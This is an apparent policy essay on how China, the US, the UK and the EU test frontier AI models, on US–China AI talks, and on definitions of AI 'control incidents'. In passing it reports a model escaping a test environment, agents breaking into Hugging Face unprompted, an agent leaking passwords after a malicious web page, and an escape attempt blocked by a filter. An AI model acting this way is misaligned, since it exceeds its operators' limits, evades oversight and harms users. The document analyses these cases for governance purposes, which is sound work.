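A country can test AI models without a central institute. In the report by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo says foreign observers spent much of the past two years asking where China's safety institute was, and suggests that this may have been the wrong question. He describes China as building a distributed network of laboratories, governance institutes, standards bodies and evaluators. CAICT's tests of coding models and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for scheming and self-replication support his account. Foreign organisations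 also test Chinese models. Britain's institute was testing Kimi K3 when the model got out of its test environment.

The American case shows that a central institute is not enough either. The American institute, CAISI, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but it cannot make any of them hand over a model and no longer publishes its findings.

Triolo's doubts support the conclusion that nobody can be sure an independent tester has examined a Chinese frontier model before its release, but not the broader claim that Chinese models go untested. His main concerns are the Shanghai laboratory's conflicts of interest and whether it could demand a rival's unreleased model. He thinks China still has to combine its institutions into a trusted national capability, with a role comparable to those that Britain's institute and independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research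 are beginning to play in the West.

A network has some advantages over a single institute, because its testers can check one another's work and a minister cannot silence them all by removing one director. But a network can also leave a danger untested. When the Shanghai laboratory left biology and chemistry out of its February 2026 update, no other member had a duty to cover them. The Chinese government could solve much of this problem without creating a new institute, by assigning each major danger to a named tester and giving that tester a right of access.

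### Does mandatory filing make China stricter?

The opposite argument is that China must be stricter about AI safety, because a Chinese company must file before it offers a chatbot to the public, while American and British companies face no such requirement.

Both premises are broadly correct. The filing is a real obligation, and officials have removed products that lacked one. The mistake is to assume that a compulsory check must cover the dangers that matter most. Two invented models show the problem:

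| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers in the filing test | 96% | 85% |
| Known software flaws it can turn into working attacks | 80 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Result against the 90% pass mark | Passes | Fails |

Model B fails the filing test because it often gives forbidden answers about history and politics, so the test would keep it from the public. Model A is more dangerous because it could help a criminal break into a hospital, but the standard has no separate pass mark for that ability.

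China is stricter than the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU about public content and about who may open a service, but not about the most severe dangers of frontier models. The EU has the strictest rules on paper for those dangers, because it requires developers of the largest models to look for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. The British and American governments examine some of those abilities with more expertise than a filing involves, but only with the developer's consent.

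The filing system could still become an advantage for China. Officials could add tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons to a procedure that companies already have to complete, whereas the United States would probably need a new law to make such tests compulsory. The main obstacle is that Chinese regulators focus on content. In July 2026 Graylin found comparatively little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse.

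### One open-weight model in four jurisdictions

Suppose a developer finishes a model with 1 trillion parameters and plans to publish its weights in four weeks. Training took 2 × 10^25 calculations, about as many as the largest Chinese models released by October 2026 are thought to have used. In the developer's own tests, the model turns most known software flaws into working attacks.

A Chinese developer would need a filing for its own public chatbot, but probably not for releasing the weights alone. The model is below the size thresholds in the export controls proposed in October, with half the parameters and a fifth of the computing they specify. If it ranked among the world's top ten, the developer would still need a licence, though an automatic one might be enough for open weights. If officials decided that the model fell under the proposed ban on adaptive malicious code, the developer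 could not use an automatic licence and would probably have to keep the weights private. The proposal was still a draft in late November, so the developer would decide whether to delay release, as Z.AI did when it held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

**The United States.** The classified test measures the model's cyber ability. If the NSA designated it a covered frontier model, the government could ask for 30 days with it, two days more than the developer had planned. Trusted partners could then start repairing their systems before everyone else got the weights. But the developer could refuse and publish on schedule. The Commerce Department might turn to export controls, but American export rules generally exempt published technology, so the department would have to act before the weights were published. California's rules for frontier developers would not apply, because the model used too little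 computing power, and Illinois's audits have not begun.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute could ask for early access, look for ways around the safeguards and advise the developer to fix them. If the developer refused, the institute could download the weights on release day and publish a warning, but by then attackers would have the weights too.

The model used twice the computing power at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, so the developer would have to notify the Commission, attack its own model to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks. The Act exempts many open-source models from some duties, but not those with systemic risk. The rules also apply to foreign developers that offer a model in Europe. A developer could try to avoid the rules by barring European users in its licence, although copies would still reach Europe.

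The EU's rules are the most demanding, but they are easiest to enforce against a company with European customers or property. The Commission could fine a large American company and collect the money. It would have much more trouble doing so with a small foreign laboratory that published its model's weights and earned nothing in Europe.

None of the four governments can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. After that, governments can only warn operators, speed up repairs and prosecute attackers. The June executive order made such prosecutions a priority for the US attorney general. The weeks before publication therefore matter most for this model, and in China, the United States and Britain the developer largely decides what happens during that time.

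### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The meeting produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Chinese side objected to American chip controls, and the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. The Asia Society blames this mainly on the talks' reliance on diplomats and security officials, who had no technical institutions to support them.

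Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. China did not describe the agenda in its announcement, but its ambassador in Washington had called for a "race to the top" on safety, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

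Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, China Daily reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

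In a November speech, Bessent said the two countries were setting up the channel so that each could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). More than six weeks after the Washington summit, a shared approach to testing was therefore still a hope.

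Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But no written statement from the meeting included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

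Those details matter because a person can be "involved" without exercising much judgement, as when an officer has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a notable change for Trump, who had said in May that it was hard to agree on guardrails while the two countries were competing.

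The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but each government can only share what it knows. Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, while many American reports about misbehaving agents would be voluntary. Chinese officials may therefore learn of some incidents that American officials would miss. But they may be reluctant to share these incidents, since Beijing does not require companies to disclose them even to the Chinese public.

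### Agreeing on what counts as an incident

A warning is useful only if both sides understand it the same way. On 16 October 2026, three American bodies, including the NSA, published definitions that could be a starting point. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and breaks limits set by its operator. A "near-miss" is an event that stops short of this but poses a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that the three bodies treat behaviour as instructed if an attacker caused it with hidden instructions.

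Recent cases show where these definitions fit Chinese practice and where they do not:

- OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without instructions to do so. This would be a control incident in the United States. TC260's emergency guide does not mention loss of control, so a Chinese company would probably report it as a cyberattack.
- An OpenClaw agent reads a malicious web page and sends out its user's passwords. Both countries would treat this mainly as a cybersecurity problem.
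- An OpenClaw agent without an emergency cut-off keeps placing financial orders. MIIT's platform called this running out of control (*shikong*). The American agencies would probably agree, since unauthorised transactions are among their examples.
- An agent tries to leave its test environment, but a filter stops it. The Americans could call this a near-miss. The Chinese guide grades incidents largely by the damage they cause, so it might receive the lowest grade or none.

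Chinese experts have asked for work of this kind. Before the May summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposed discussing terms, exchanging evaluation methods and holding joint or parallel exercises. She warned that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. For example, if an escaped Chinese agent entered an American power company's network, a quick explanation from Beijing that Washington believed could prevent retaliation.

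Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports and test methods, but wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks defined by the United States alone. Beijing is therefore unlikely to adopt the October definitions unchanged. Officials might find it easier to negotiate a joint list of example cases, because they could agree that the Hugging Face break-in warranted a call without agreeing on a theory of control.

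Graylin and colleagues describe a similar proposal from the 2026 Shanghai conference, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies. The two governments would keep their own laws but share incident categories, a reporting format and thresholds for urgency. They would also recognise some of each other's tests. Graylin considers the naval precedent valuable because the two sides expected to remain adversaries. He also reports that his Chinese contacts doubted that the United States would honour an agreement, which is a serious obstacle.

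Shared tests would be harder to arrange than shared terms. CAISSI is a government office and CnAISDA is a network, so it is unclear who would sign for the Chinese side or who could promise access to a company's model. According to the Asia Society, American officials, including those at CAISSI's predecessor, had not engaged seriously with China's safety researchers by mid-2026. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a system to assess its safety, but many in Washington see such requests as attempts to obtain American technology. Access is also unequal, because Americans can download many Chinese frontier models while most leading American models are closed.

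The chances of success would also depend on what is tested. A joint cyber test could reveal how each country attacks networks. The Asia Society suggests that biological, chemical and nuclear risks may be easier to start with, since neither government wants knowledge of such weapons to spread to other groups. The two sides could compare how they check a model's refusals without sharing the model or the most dangerous questions. Graylin likewise expected in July that proposals about misuse would do better than proposals about loss of control. Xi's words in Shenzhen suggest that Beijing is now at least willing to discuss both misuse and loss of control.
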